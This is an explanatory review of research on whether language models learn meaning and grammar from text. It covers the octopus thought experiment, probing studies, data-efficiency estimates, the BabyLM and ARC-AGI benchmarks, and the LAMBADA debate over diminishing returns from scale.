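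Michael thought this part might be small, and illustrated the point with another story about the octopus. O has never seen a colour, but from listening to the cable it has learned where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and strong to washed out. It then comes ashore, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and the other ends of the scales look like. O can now pick out lavender, which nobody has shown it. When Michael asked where O had learned the meaning of "lavender", he could only answer "partly underwater, and partly on land".

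Bender accepted in the chat that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could in principle use the patterns in text "to get a long ways". This position is much weaker than the slogan that text cannot teach meaning, and it implies that O lacked only a little information when it left the water.

The same idea is familiar from statistics. Someone reading a diary that records only how many ice creams its owner ate each day could infer that there are two kinds of day, and how often one kind follows the other, without knowing that the days were hot and cold. A few temperature readings would then be enough to label every day in the diary.

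Researchers have since tried versions of this on real models. In work published in 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples of direction words matched to positions on a grid, or of colour names matched to numerical codes. They then tested the models on new directions and colours. The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest, GPT-3, often got the new words right. To check that it was not just repeating codes from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of directions or colours. The grids and codes were text, so they gave the models only a limited kind of contact with the world, but the task is close to what O does on the beach.

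Jack Merullo, Pavlick and colleagues went further in the same year with real photographs. They took a language model trained only on text and a separate image network, and left the parameters of both unchanged. They trained only a linear map that converted the image network's output into input for the language model. The combined system could then describe photographs and answer questions about them. It worked to some extent even with an image network trained without any words. A linear map is too simple to have taught the language model what a dog is, so the text must have given the model an internal arrangement of concepts that roughly matched the one the image network had learned from images.

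Bender and Koller's photograph test still came out as they expected, since the text-only model could not describe a picture until someone connected it to images. But these experiments count against the paper's stronger claim that working out meaning from form is "hopeless" without access to the speakers' world.

### Proofs about what text can teach

The argument is about what is possible in principle, so it seems suited to mathematics. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that has no contact with the world but can use assertions, such as the lines in a unit test, to find out whether two expressions are equal. They asked whether the learner could build representations that preserve relations such as "means the same as". This is a weaker requirement than learning Bender and Koller's full relation between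 language and the world.

Whether assertions are enough to teach meaning depends on the language. They are enough if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "3 + 5" does in arithmetic. If the value can change with context, the problem can become uncomputable, meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to solve it. In a program, for example, the value of "x + 5" depends on the value x was given earlier. English also has many words, such as "she" and "yesterday", that refer to different things in different contexts.

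Merrill and colleagues concluded that language models "appear to be fundamentally limited". That is reasonable as a statement about perfect emulation, and their result gave Bender and Koller's side a more rigorous argument than the octopus thought experiment. But it is a worst-case result: there are some languages of this kind that no learner can emulate perfectly. It does not show how often a learner would go wrong with English, and a model could be wrong about some strange cases and still be right about nearly everything people say.

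A 2022 proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen was more favourable to the models. It showed that a perfect language model's probabilities reveal which sentences imply which others, provided that writers avoid telling readers what they already know. Someone who has written that it is pouring with rain, for example, will rarely add that it is raining. A sentence implied by the last one is therefore about as unlikely as a repetition.

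When Merrill, Linzen and others tried this on real models in 2024, the probabilities did carry information about which sentences follow logically from others, and a test based on them did well above chance. But the test worked in the opposite direction to the one expected, because sentences that followed logically from earlier ones were more likely than the theory predicted. This is because people repeat themselves, especially when they explain things. So meaning leaves traces in text, and models pick up some of them, but not necessarily the ones a tidy theory of communication would predict.

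### The Othello experiments

Researchers can also investigate what a model learns from text by looking inside it. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small transformer to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, with no picture or description of the board.

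The model learned to suggest legal moves almost every time. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which change throughout the game. Li's team therefore looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a second, small network, called a probe, to guess the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers, and it was wrong less than 2% of the time.

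A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li's team also changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, for instance with one disc flipped. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even in positions that could not arise in a real game. This shows that it used the internal board to choose its predictions. Neel Nanda later found that the board was stored more simply than Li's team had thought. The model recorded each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported that several other kinds of language model also learned the layout of the board from lists of moves.

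Charles Jin and Martin Rinard at MIT found something similar with programs, the kind of example that Bender and Koller used. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, each preceded by some examples of its input and output. A probe could partly recover the robot's position after each step from the model's internal numbers, although the training text never described the steps in between. Bender and Koller had excluded this kind of input-output information from their Java case and then discussed it under unit tests, so the experiment tests their concession more than their original claim.

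These results are strong evidence against the idea that learning to predict form can only teach a system about form, but they are weaker evidence about natural language. Othello has 64 squares and a few strict rules, and a list of moves completely determines the board, while a conversation about coconuts determines far less about the coconuts.

Good prediction does not guarantee a good internal model either. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns, but their predictions implied a street map with streets that do not exist. When Vafa's team forced one of the models to take occasional detours, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Another model, trained on random routes, did much better. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets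 well. When they adapted it to calculate the forces involved, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

O might therefore know a good deal about the islands and still be dangerously wrong about bears. That would partly agree with Bender and Koller's story, but O would be wrong because its understanding of the islands was faulty. If form teaches nothing about the world, O can have no understanding of the islands at all.

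### Disputes over the definition

Other critics rejected the definition of meaning that the argument starts from. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Knowing what "Tuesday" means, for example, is mostly knowing how it relates to Monday, weeks and plans, and nobody learns it by looking at an object. On this view, researchers cannot tell from a model's training data or training task whether it has concepts. They have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, which is roughly what the Othello experiments do.

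Bender and Koller had answered an earlier form of this objection. They accepted that a network's internal numbers capture which words are similar, but considered this only a weak reflection of meaning because nothing connects the numbers to the world. The numbers would not be enough, for example, to build a coconut catapult. This argument is convincing for words for physical objects, such as "coconut", but much less so for words such as "Tuesday". It also assumes that the numbers contain only information about similarity, whereas later experiments found that they contain more.

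Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accepted that words need a connection to the world but argued in 2023 that a language model's words may already have one. They drew on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community that included people who could tell the two apart. The words in a model's training text also come from people who use them to talk about things, so the model may inherit the connection in the same way.

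O's main handicap in the original story is that it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Putnam could not pick out an elm either, so this inability does not seem to prove that O's words mean nothing. However, philosophers often add that a speaker has to intend to use a word as others do, and whether a language model has anything like an intention is just as controversial. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right and the model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, its advice about catapults could still be useless.

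Bender and Koller's argument covers two kinds of meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, relates it to an old distinction between what an expression means in the language and what a speaker wants to communicate by using it. A model might learn the first from text without ever having anything it wants to communicate. Most of the experiments are about the first kind, and someone who thinks that real understanding requires intentions can accept all their results.

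### Systems that learn from more than text

Most current chatbots no longer fit Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. Developers train many of them on captioned images, which supply the connection missing from the photograph example. Human feedback gives them some information about whether an answer did what the user wanted, and Bender and Koller had suggested learning from conversations marked as successful or not. Reinforcement learning on programming problems lets models learn from what their programs do. Bender and Koller said that with such additions a system could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent people's intents. They agreed on this with "Experience Grounds Language", a paper by Yonatan Bisk and others that a later section discusses.

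So a chatbot's success in 2026 does not refute the paper. That success is also probably less due to developers adding what the paper said was missing than a defender could claim. InstructGPT's human feedback covered tens of thousands of prompts, while its pretraining text ran to hundreds of billions of tokens. So little feedback could hardly have taught the model what most English words mean, though it could easily have taught the model how to use what it had learned from text. Images do not seem essential either, at least for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, a text-only Chinese model released in January 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, though its training included checks on its answers.

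Michael thought the paper had a practical lesson that did not depend on the octopus thought experiment. A model trained on web text learns what encyclopedias state, what people commonly believe, what American schools teach and what the news reports. These overlap with the truth and with each other, but nothing in the training task gives true statements a special status. The people who use or adapt the model have to define what counts as a fact. This point holds up well, given how often later chatbots have stated falsehoods fluently. A model could have this problem even if it had learned a great deal about meaning.

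### Where the debate stands

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had tried some logic questions on GPT-3 to show his group that it was only a party trick. After trying more, he had to admit to them that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". In October 2020 he wrote a blog post asking whether language models could achieve understanding. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report on large pretrained models, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) thought it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding. But they knew of no definitive reason why the models could not, so scepticism about future models might be "premature".

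He has since become more confident. In a later interview, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he said there was a lot of evidence that models learn to map words to concepts people would recognise, which suggested that they were "on the road to true understanding". He added that understanding would not make them trustworthy, just as it does not make people trustworthy. In *Machine understanding*, a review in a cognitive science journal, Chen, Grimm and colleagues likewise write that large language models "appear to possess some understanding of language". "Some" implies that understanding comes in degrees, whereas Bender and Koller concluded that learning from form alone cannot provide any.

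Bender has not changed her mind. Her course slides from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, still presented Bender and Koller's argument. In *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argues that any sense in their output comes from the reader, as it did when A read O's message about the catapult. Her position is consistent, because an argument from definitions does not weaken when the output improves. For the same reason, it was not a reliable guide to what larger models would be able to do. When she and Koller named something they thought a pure language model could not do, they chose a sum that GPT-3 could almost certainly have done already.

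## The 2019 estimate of how much text a model needs to learn grammar

In 2019, three researchers measured how quickly language models learned grammar and estimated that some quite simple rules would take more text than anyone could realistically provide. This is a different problem from the one Bender and Koller raised a year later, which doesn't apply to grammar because any large collection of text contains millions of grammatical sentences to learn from.

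### 125 small networks

For *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 language models. The models were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer, which read one word at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary of what they have read. They came in five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units in each of two layers. The researchers trained each size on 2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words of Wikipedia, and repeated every combination with five different samples of text. They could therefore separate the effects of model size and data, which is not possible by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3.

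The main test was subject-verb agreement. A network passed an item if it gave "The author has books" a higher probability than "The author have books", so a network that guessed would score 50%. Some items put a distracting noun near the verb, and others tested agreement with words such as "himself". The researchers used only very common verbs so that even the networks with the least training would have seen both forms.

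| Construction | Example, with the right form first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verb next to its subject | The author has/have books | over 99% with at least 10 million words |
| Verb after a clause with "that" | The movie that the guards like has/have drama | up to about 80% |
| Verb inside a clause without "that" | The movies the security guard has/have are good | levelled off at about 70% |
| Pronoun after a clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/themselves | 61–76% |

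Larger networks did better up to 400 units per layer, with no sign of improvement beyond that. Increasing the training text from 2 to 10 million words helped a lot, as did going from 20 to 40 million, but there was no evidence of an overall gain from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million.

The strangest result was that the networks did poorly on sentences like "The authors laugh and have books", where no other noun comes between the subject and its verbs. Going from 10 to 80 million words did not help. The networks did better when the first verb phrase was longer, as in "The authors know many different languages and have books". Someone who knows the rule for subject-verb agreement would find the short sentence at least as easy, so the networks had probably learned something narrower than that rule.

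Van Schijndel and colleagues also looked at two transformers, GPT (OpenAI's 2018 predecessor to GPT-2) and the smaller version of BERT. GPT had learned from a billion words and BERT from 3.3 billion, but in seven of the ten subject-verb conditions neither did better than the small LSTMs.

The researchers acknowledged that this comparison was much less careful than the main experiment. They took the transformer scores from Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, who had used the original verbs, some of them uncommon. He had also compared the probabilities of the two verb forms at the verb's position, while the LSTM scores depended on the probability of the whole sentence. He had given BERT only the words before the verb, whereas Yoav Goldberg had given it the words on both sides, as in training, and reported much better results. Van Schijndel and colleagues thought that Goldberg's method made the task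 too easy, because a model given the end of the sentence depends less on identifying where a clause stops. Their objection is fair, but withholding half of BERT's usual input makes the test a poor measure of what BERT has learned.

### The extrapolation

The researchers then asked how much text an LSTM would need to match people on the constructions where it still fell short. They assumed that each doubling of the text removes the same share of the remaining errors. If that share is r, then after n doublings:

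errors left = starting errors × (1 − r)ⁿ

text needed = starting text × 2ⁿ

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a network trained on 40 million tokens needs to halve its errors. If each doubling of the training text removes 8% of the remaining errors, this takes about 8.3 doublings, or 12.7 billion tokens. If each doubling removes 16%, it takes about four doublings, or 630 million tokens. A rate twice as high therefore reduces the text needed by a factor of about 20.

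Van Schijndel and colleagues based their estimate on how much accuracy on each construction improved when the training data doubled from 20 to 40 million words, the most successful doubling they had observed. At those rates, every remaining construction would need at least about 10 billion tokens for human-like accuracy. They wrote that most would need trillions for 99.99% accuracy, which they called "an impractically large amount of training data".

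They also published projections based on the other two doublings, and these show how little the data could support any particular number. These are the tokens needed for human-like accuracy:

| Construction | Rate from 10→20 million | Rate from 20→40 million | Rate from 40→80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know many different languages and have" | 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 10 billion | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Verb after a clause with "that" | 7 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion | 20 billion |
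| Verb inside a clause without "that" | 5 trillion | 80 trillion | 100 billion |
| "himself" in a simple sentence | never | 600 billion | 20 trillion |

"Never" means that errors increased at that step. For the first construction, the highest estimate has 68 more zeros than the lowest. Van Schijndel and colleagues presented their choice of doubling as conservative, and for most constructions it was. But the doublings on either side of it produced no clear overall improvement, so the rates were probably mostly noise.

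It was reasonable to assume a fixed percentage per doubling of the data. A few months later, OpenAI's scaling laws described falling prediction loss with the same kind of curve, and many people took them as good news. On such a curve, models keep improving steadily only if their developers can keep doubling the data. Yonatan Bisk and co-authors cited the 2019 estimate in a wider argument against relying on text, discussed in the next section.

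### Trillions of tokens

Training sets passed the lower figure almost immediately. Linzen later estimated that RoBERTa had learned from about 28 billion words by July 2019, and T5 from about 130 billion by October. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in 2020. Meta's Llama 3 used up to 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Such figures are scarce for the leading models of 2026 because developers often treat their training data as a trade secret.

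"Impractically large" was the wrong description of trillions of tokens, but most of the projections, taken literally, are still out of reach. On the rates the researchers chose, GPT-3's training set would be enough for human-like accuracy on three of the eight remaining constructions, and Llama 3's would be enough for six. The construction in "The authors laugh and have books" would require about 10³² tokens. "Trillions" also understated the projections for 99.99% accuracy, which were 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens or more for nine of the eleven constructions, at least 20,000 times the size of Llama 3's training set.

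Today's models need far less text than that to write such sentences correctly, in large part because transformers replaced LSTMs. In 2020 Jennifer Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of model on between 1 and 40 million words, and found that a model's design affected its grammatical accuracy much more than the amount of text did. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues trained transformers similar to BERT on up to a billion words. They found that 10 to 100 million words were enough to learn most of the grammatical features they tested, but that common-sense knowledge took far more.

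These results support van Schijndel and colleagues' 2019 call for better designs. They count against the researchers' guess that models might need built-in sentence structure or direct training on grammar, since ordinary transformers have neither. The extrapolation was also of little use for predicting what transformers would do, though the researchers had only claimed that it applied to LSTMs.

Most research on the question now uses a larger test called BLiMP, which also consists of pairs of sentences. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) describes it as 67,000 pairs covering 67 contrasts, with 96.4% human agreement. That figure is for majority votes. Individuals chose the right sentence about 89% of the time in the test creators' 2020 trial, so a model that scores in the high eighties does about as well as one person.

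Larger models and those trained on more text generally score higher, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what these models know about syntax. But scores vary a lot between kinds of sentence. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that simple agreement is easy for models, but they do worse when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. People also make more mistakes in those sentences, and van Schijndel and colleagues cited human error rates approaching 25% in some of them.

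### How much language a child hears

The 2019 estimate was partly a criticism of how inefficiently models learn. Even if developers could find trillions of tokens, models would still need vastly more language than children do to learn the same rules. Linzen (2020) argued in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that researchers were ignoring this difference because their benchmarks gave models no credit for learning from less text. T5 had beaten BERT by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with much the same method and about 40 times as much text. Such scores reflect differences in training data and computing power as much as differences between models.

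Linzen collected several estimates of how much language children hear. Recordings from the home of an MIT professor showed that his child heard or produced about eight million words between 9 and 24 months of age. Children in poorer Western families hear about three million words a year. The Tsimane people of Bolivia spend about a fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as three to seven million words a year, or up to 100 million by the age of 12. Llama 3's training set was roughly 100,000 times larger than that 12-year total.

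A common reply is that children also see the world, move around in it and get answers when they speak. Linzen accepted this but doubted that any plausible amount of other experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and T5's 130 billion. To test this, he proposed that researchers train models on standard sets of text, some smaller than 100 million words, and rank the models on carefully designed tests in several languages.

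Brown and colleagues cited Linzen's paper in listing GPT-3's limitations. They conceded that GPT-3 was pretrained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and they called better sample efficiency an important goal. But they claimed some progress on a different kind of efficiency, because GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A model can be very inefficient in pretraining and still learn a new task quickly afterwards, but people debating efficiency often conflate the two.

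Linzen had said from the start that language models were clearly getting better at practical tasks. He was asking whether they were getting closer to learning as people do, so the usefulness of a chatbot doesn't prove him wrong.

### The BabyLM challenges

Linzen and others put a version of his proposal into practice in 2023 with BabyLM, an annual competition to train the best model on limited text. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. The organisers supply a suitable collection, which includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, but entrants can use other text. The 2023 competition attracted 162 models, and the best did surprisingly well, as Wilcox and colleagues report:

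| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | about 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | about 28 billion words | 87% | 79% |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% |
| Best of the organisers' standard models | 100 million words | 75% | 70% |

ELC-BERT, a small model trained on 100 million words, matched Llama 2 on BLiMP, although Llama 2 has many more parameters and was trained on thousands of times more text. ELC-BERT is a transformer with a few technical changes, none of which builds in knowledge of English grammar. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of tests that include sentence-pair questions like those in MNLI. Llama 2 was tested on them with examples in its prompt, while the other models were fine-tuned.

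However, ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and children don't hear everything repeated that way. Wilcox and colleagues later limited it to 20 passes. Its scores fell only slightly, but that left it about level with other top entries. They concluded that models can learn a lot of grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

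Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones. This brought only marginal gains in 2023, and changes to the network or the training task worked better. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of this year's competition, reports that no entry trained on text and images beat the organisers' own models. No entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. These results so far agree with Linzen's suspicion that other kinds of experience would not close the gap. But the evidence is weak, since the 2025 image track had only one entry and the organisers' image data may have held entrants back.

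In 2025 the organisers limited the total text a model could process in the main track to a billion words, counting repeats, or about ten passes over the training data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner on language tasks scored 58.4. The previous year's winning design scored up to 63.0 when retrained under the new limit, so entrants had not improved on it. Some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but trailed it on GLUE. The organisers also found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. The few-shot ability that Brown and colleagues pointed to therefore seems to depend on the large amount of pretraining that they acknowledged as a weakness.

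The 2026 results are due at a workshop in Budapest at the end of October. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French-language entry, reports that the best BLiMP score in the main track was 80.75% as of 6 May. The best scores on similar tests were 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. The English score is lower than in 2023, probably in part because of the limit on repeats.

World knowledge is a much bigger problem. In one test, the model has to choose which of two sentences makes more sense given some everyday fact, so guessing would score about 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top score of 59.54% on the main track's leaderboard when it was written. Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a hundred million words contain plenty of evidence about grammar but not nearly enough about the world.

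In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) doubt that researchers can learn much about children from these competitions. They point out that models trained on realistic text generally still score below humans on tests of syntax, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text, and the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track used none. They also object that the rules still allow ten passes over the training text.

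In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers only on transcripts of conversations with children, about 10 million words in total, and tested how the models formed questions. The question form of "The boy who has talked can read" is "Can the boy who has talked read?" A learner who moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would get "Has the boy who talked can read?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, but the models' choices fitted the wrong rule better than the right one.

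The broader objection of 2019 has held up better than its numerical estimate. Transformers can learn most of the grammar tested in BLiMP from as many words as a child hears, which van Schijndel and colleagues had reason to doubt. But nobody has yet built a model that learns from 100 million words everything a 12-year-old knows about language and the world.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

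François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, went further and made efficiency the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published that November, he argued that a high score on a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building the answers in. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his formula for a task is roughly:

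intelligence ∝ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The formula then averages over a range of tasks. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The definition is awkward for scaling, because a larger training set increases both the skill in the numerator and the experience in the denominator.

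*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, calls efficient learning a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A surgeon who took twice as long to train as her colleagues may still be the better surgeon, and for many purposes people care about skill rather than how quickly it was learned.

Chollet also published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, for example by reflecting a shape or filling in a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, numbers, shapes and goals. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that nobody could train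 on them.

### ARC-AGI from GPT-3 to 2026

For four years, language models made almost no progress on the test through larger pretraining alone. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that, with direct prompting, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5%. In a 2020 competition, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations had already solved about 20% of the tasks.

Scores then rose quickly. The later figures here come mainly from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a harder version with the same format.

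| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| ARChitects, a competition entry | 2024 | 53.5% | – |
| OpenAI's o3, early version | December 2024 | 88% | – |
| NVARC, a competition entry | 2025 | – | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96% | 84.6% |

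These systems did not all face the same hidden puzzles, and the competition entries had to run on limited hardware.

ARChitects used test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system briefly trains on that puzzle's own examples and on rotated or recoloured copies of them. Its parameters therefore change for every puzzle, which GPT-3's never did. The early version of o3, a reasoning model, instead wrote out a very large number of attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated $4,500 each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the lower cost largely to making fewer attempts in parallel.

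Other systems repeatedly propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. A company called Poetiq added such a procedure to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 31% for the model alone. NVARC's developers produced a large number of artificial puzzles for training. (Winning teams in 2025 needed hundreds of thousands.)

Some very small networks also did well. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising its answer. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, but it solved between 20% and 34% of the puzzles, depending on the set. Both beat GPT-4o, which is thousands of times larger, though neither can do anything except grid puzzles.

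Vahdati and colleagues see these results as support for Chollet's view that progress needed different designs rather than larger models. That seems half right. Larger pretraining clearly didn't solve the test, and changes to what a system does after it receives a puzzle raised scores greatly. But the highest scores come from large pretrained language models with further training, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models do better within each version of the test. It isn't clear from their survey how much of this advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from familiarity with puzzles of this kind.

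Scores typically fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, which the survey also treats as evidence of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. But a fall was to be expected, because the test's designers built the second version to defeat methods that had worked on the first. By February 2026 the best model scored only about 11 points lower on the second version. People also find the second version harder. Panels of people can solve every puzzle, but the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%.

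*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper about competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a high score on a test built around one kind of abstract puzzle may only show talent for that kind of puzzle. The artificial practice puzzles make this worry more serious, because the test is no longer unfamiliar to a system that has seen hundreds of thousands of them.

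ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the controls by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen, and counts the test as beaten when a system needs no more moves than people do. The best of the leading models scored 0.5% at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

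The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores from the same day that month: 62.7% with the standard software that connects every model to the games, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. Pretraining and model size cannot explain the 37-point difference, since both scores belong to the same model.

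Even the lower score shows that a language model can now learn many unfamiliar games with reasonable efficiency, which GPT-3 could not have done. It doesn't show that Astra is efficient by Chollet's 2019 definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game. A model that has processed trillions of words and a person who has heard a hundred million get the same score if they finish in the same number of moves.

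## The LAMBADA dispute over diminishing returns

A model that needs trillions of words might still be worth building if each increase in size kept bringing large improvements. In April 2020 a group of researchers argued that the improvements were already shrinking. Their main evidence included results on a test called LAMBADA, on which GPT-3 set a new record a month later.

### Guessing the last word

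Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 short passages from unpublished novels. A language model reads about five sentences and must predict the last word of the next. In one passage, Julia tells a man that she has already focused and he only has to click the shutter. In the final sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", the word the model must predict. Someone who saw only that sentence could as easily guess "money" or "bus".

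To find such passages, Paperno's team first discarded any whose last word was fairly easy for simple language models to predict. Two people in turn then had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten other people each got three guesses after seeing only the last sentence, and the team kept the passage only if all of them failed. About one candidate in 25 passed every step. None of the models the team tried in 2016 predicted more than 1% of the last words correctly.

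Even a careful reader probably couldn't get a perfect score on LAMBADA. The first person guessed the word in only about 15% of the candidate passages, and the second person failed on roughly four in ten of those. Some of the correct guesses on the remaining passages must have been luck.

### Five World Scopes

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) pointed out that GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG scored within a few points of each other on LAMBADA, with none above 68%. Turing-NLG had 11 times as many parameters as GPT-2. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They also cited the 2019 syntax study as a sign that adding more text was producing smaller gains. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Angeliki Lazaridou, who had helped create LAMBADA.

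They proposed giving models more kinds of experience, which they arranged in five "World Scopes":

1. a single prepared collection of text;
2. the written internet, where they placed most current research;
3. perception, such as sight and hearing;
4. embodiment, meaning the ability to act on the physical world;
5. the social world, where what the learner says has effects on other people.

They illustrated the first four with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on one collection of text might learn only that all three can be held. One trained on text from across the internet might learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. Visual input would add some information about how easily each is squashed. A robot that had handled all three would have learned that the orange is similar to the baseball in weight and texture and that, like the banana,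 it has a peel and is edible.

The internet covers more than this example suggests, since many web pages mention orange peel. But some physical knowledge is hard to put into words, and the proposal to study it was sensible whatever happened to LAMBADA scores. Like Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, the proposal concerned what text leaves out, and larger models could keep getting better at predicting text even if it left out a great deal.

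LAMBADA was an odd choice of evidence that language models need perception, because people solve its passages by reading them, without pictures or sounds. Those people have seen cameras before, but the test can't show whether a model fails because it has never seen one or because it didn't track who was holding what.

### GPT-3's score

Brown and colleagues quoted the sentence about the path forward in their GPT-3 paper and replied that the path still looked promising. The previous record on LAMBADA was Turing-NLG's 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in its prompt, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The model had learned only from text, so it made this progress within the second World Scope.

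The few-shot score was so much higher partly because the examples showed what the task required. Nothing in the passage itself shows that it ends after the next word, so a language model may reasonably give some probability to "old" after "took the", since the story could go on to mention an old camera. Brown and colleagues therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples in front of them. This format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model in the series by almost 20, so a model had to be fairly large to benefit from it.

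With that format, a GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. Radford's team had already raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2% by stopping it from choosing common words that rarely end a sentence. That filter added more than twice as many points as the elevenfold increase in size from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG.

A significant minority of the LAMBADA passages appeared in GPT-3's training text. According to Brown and colleagues, this had a negligible effect on the model's score.

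The final version of *Experience Grounds Language*, published in November 2020, no longer included the line about the path forward. Bisk and colleagues called GPT-3's gain of 8 points impressive, noted that about a quarter of the passages remained unsolved, and expected further expansion to bring more gains, but added that the slope was quickly decreasing. They were using GPT-3's zero-shot score; its few-shot score left only 14% of the passages unsolved.

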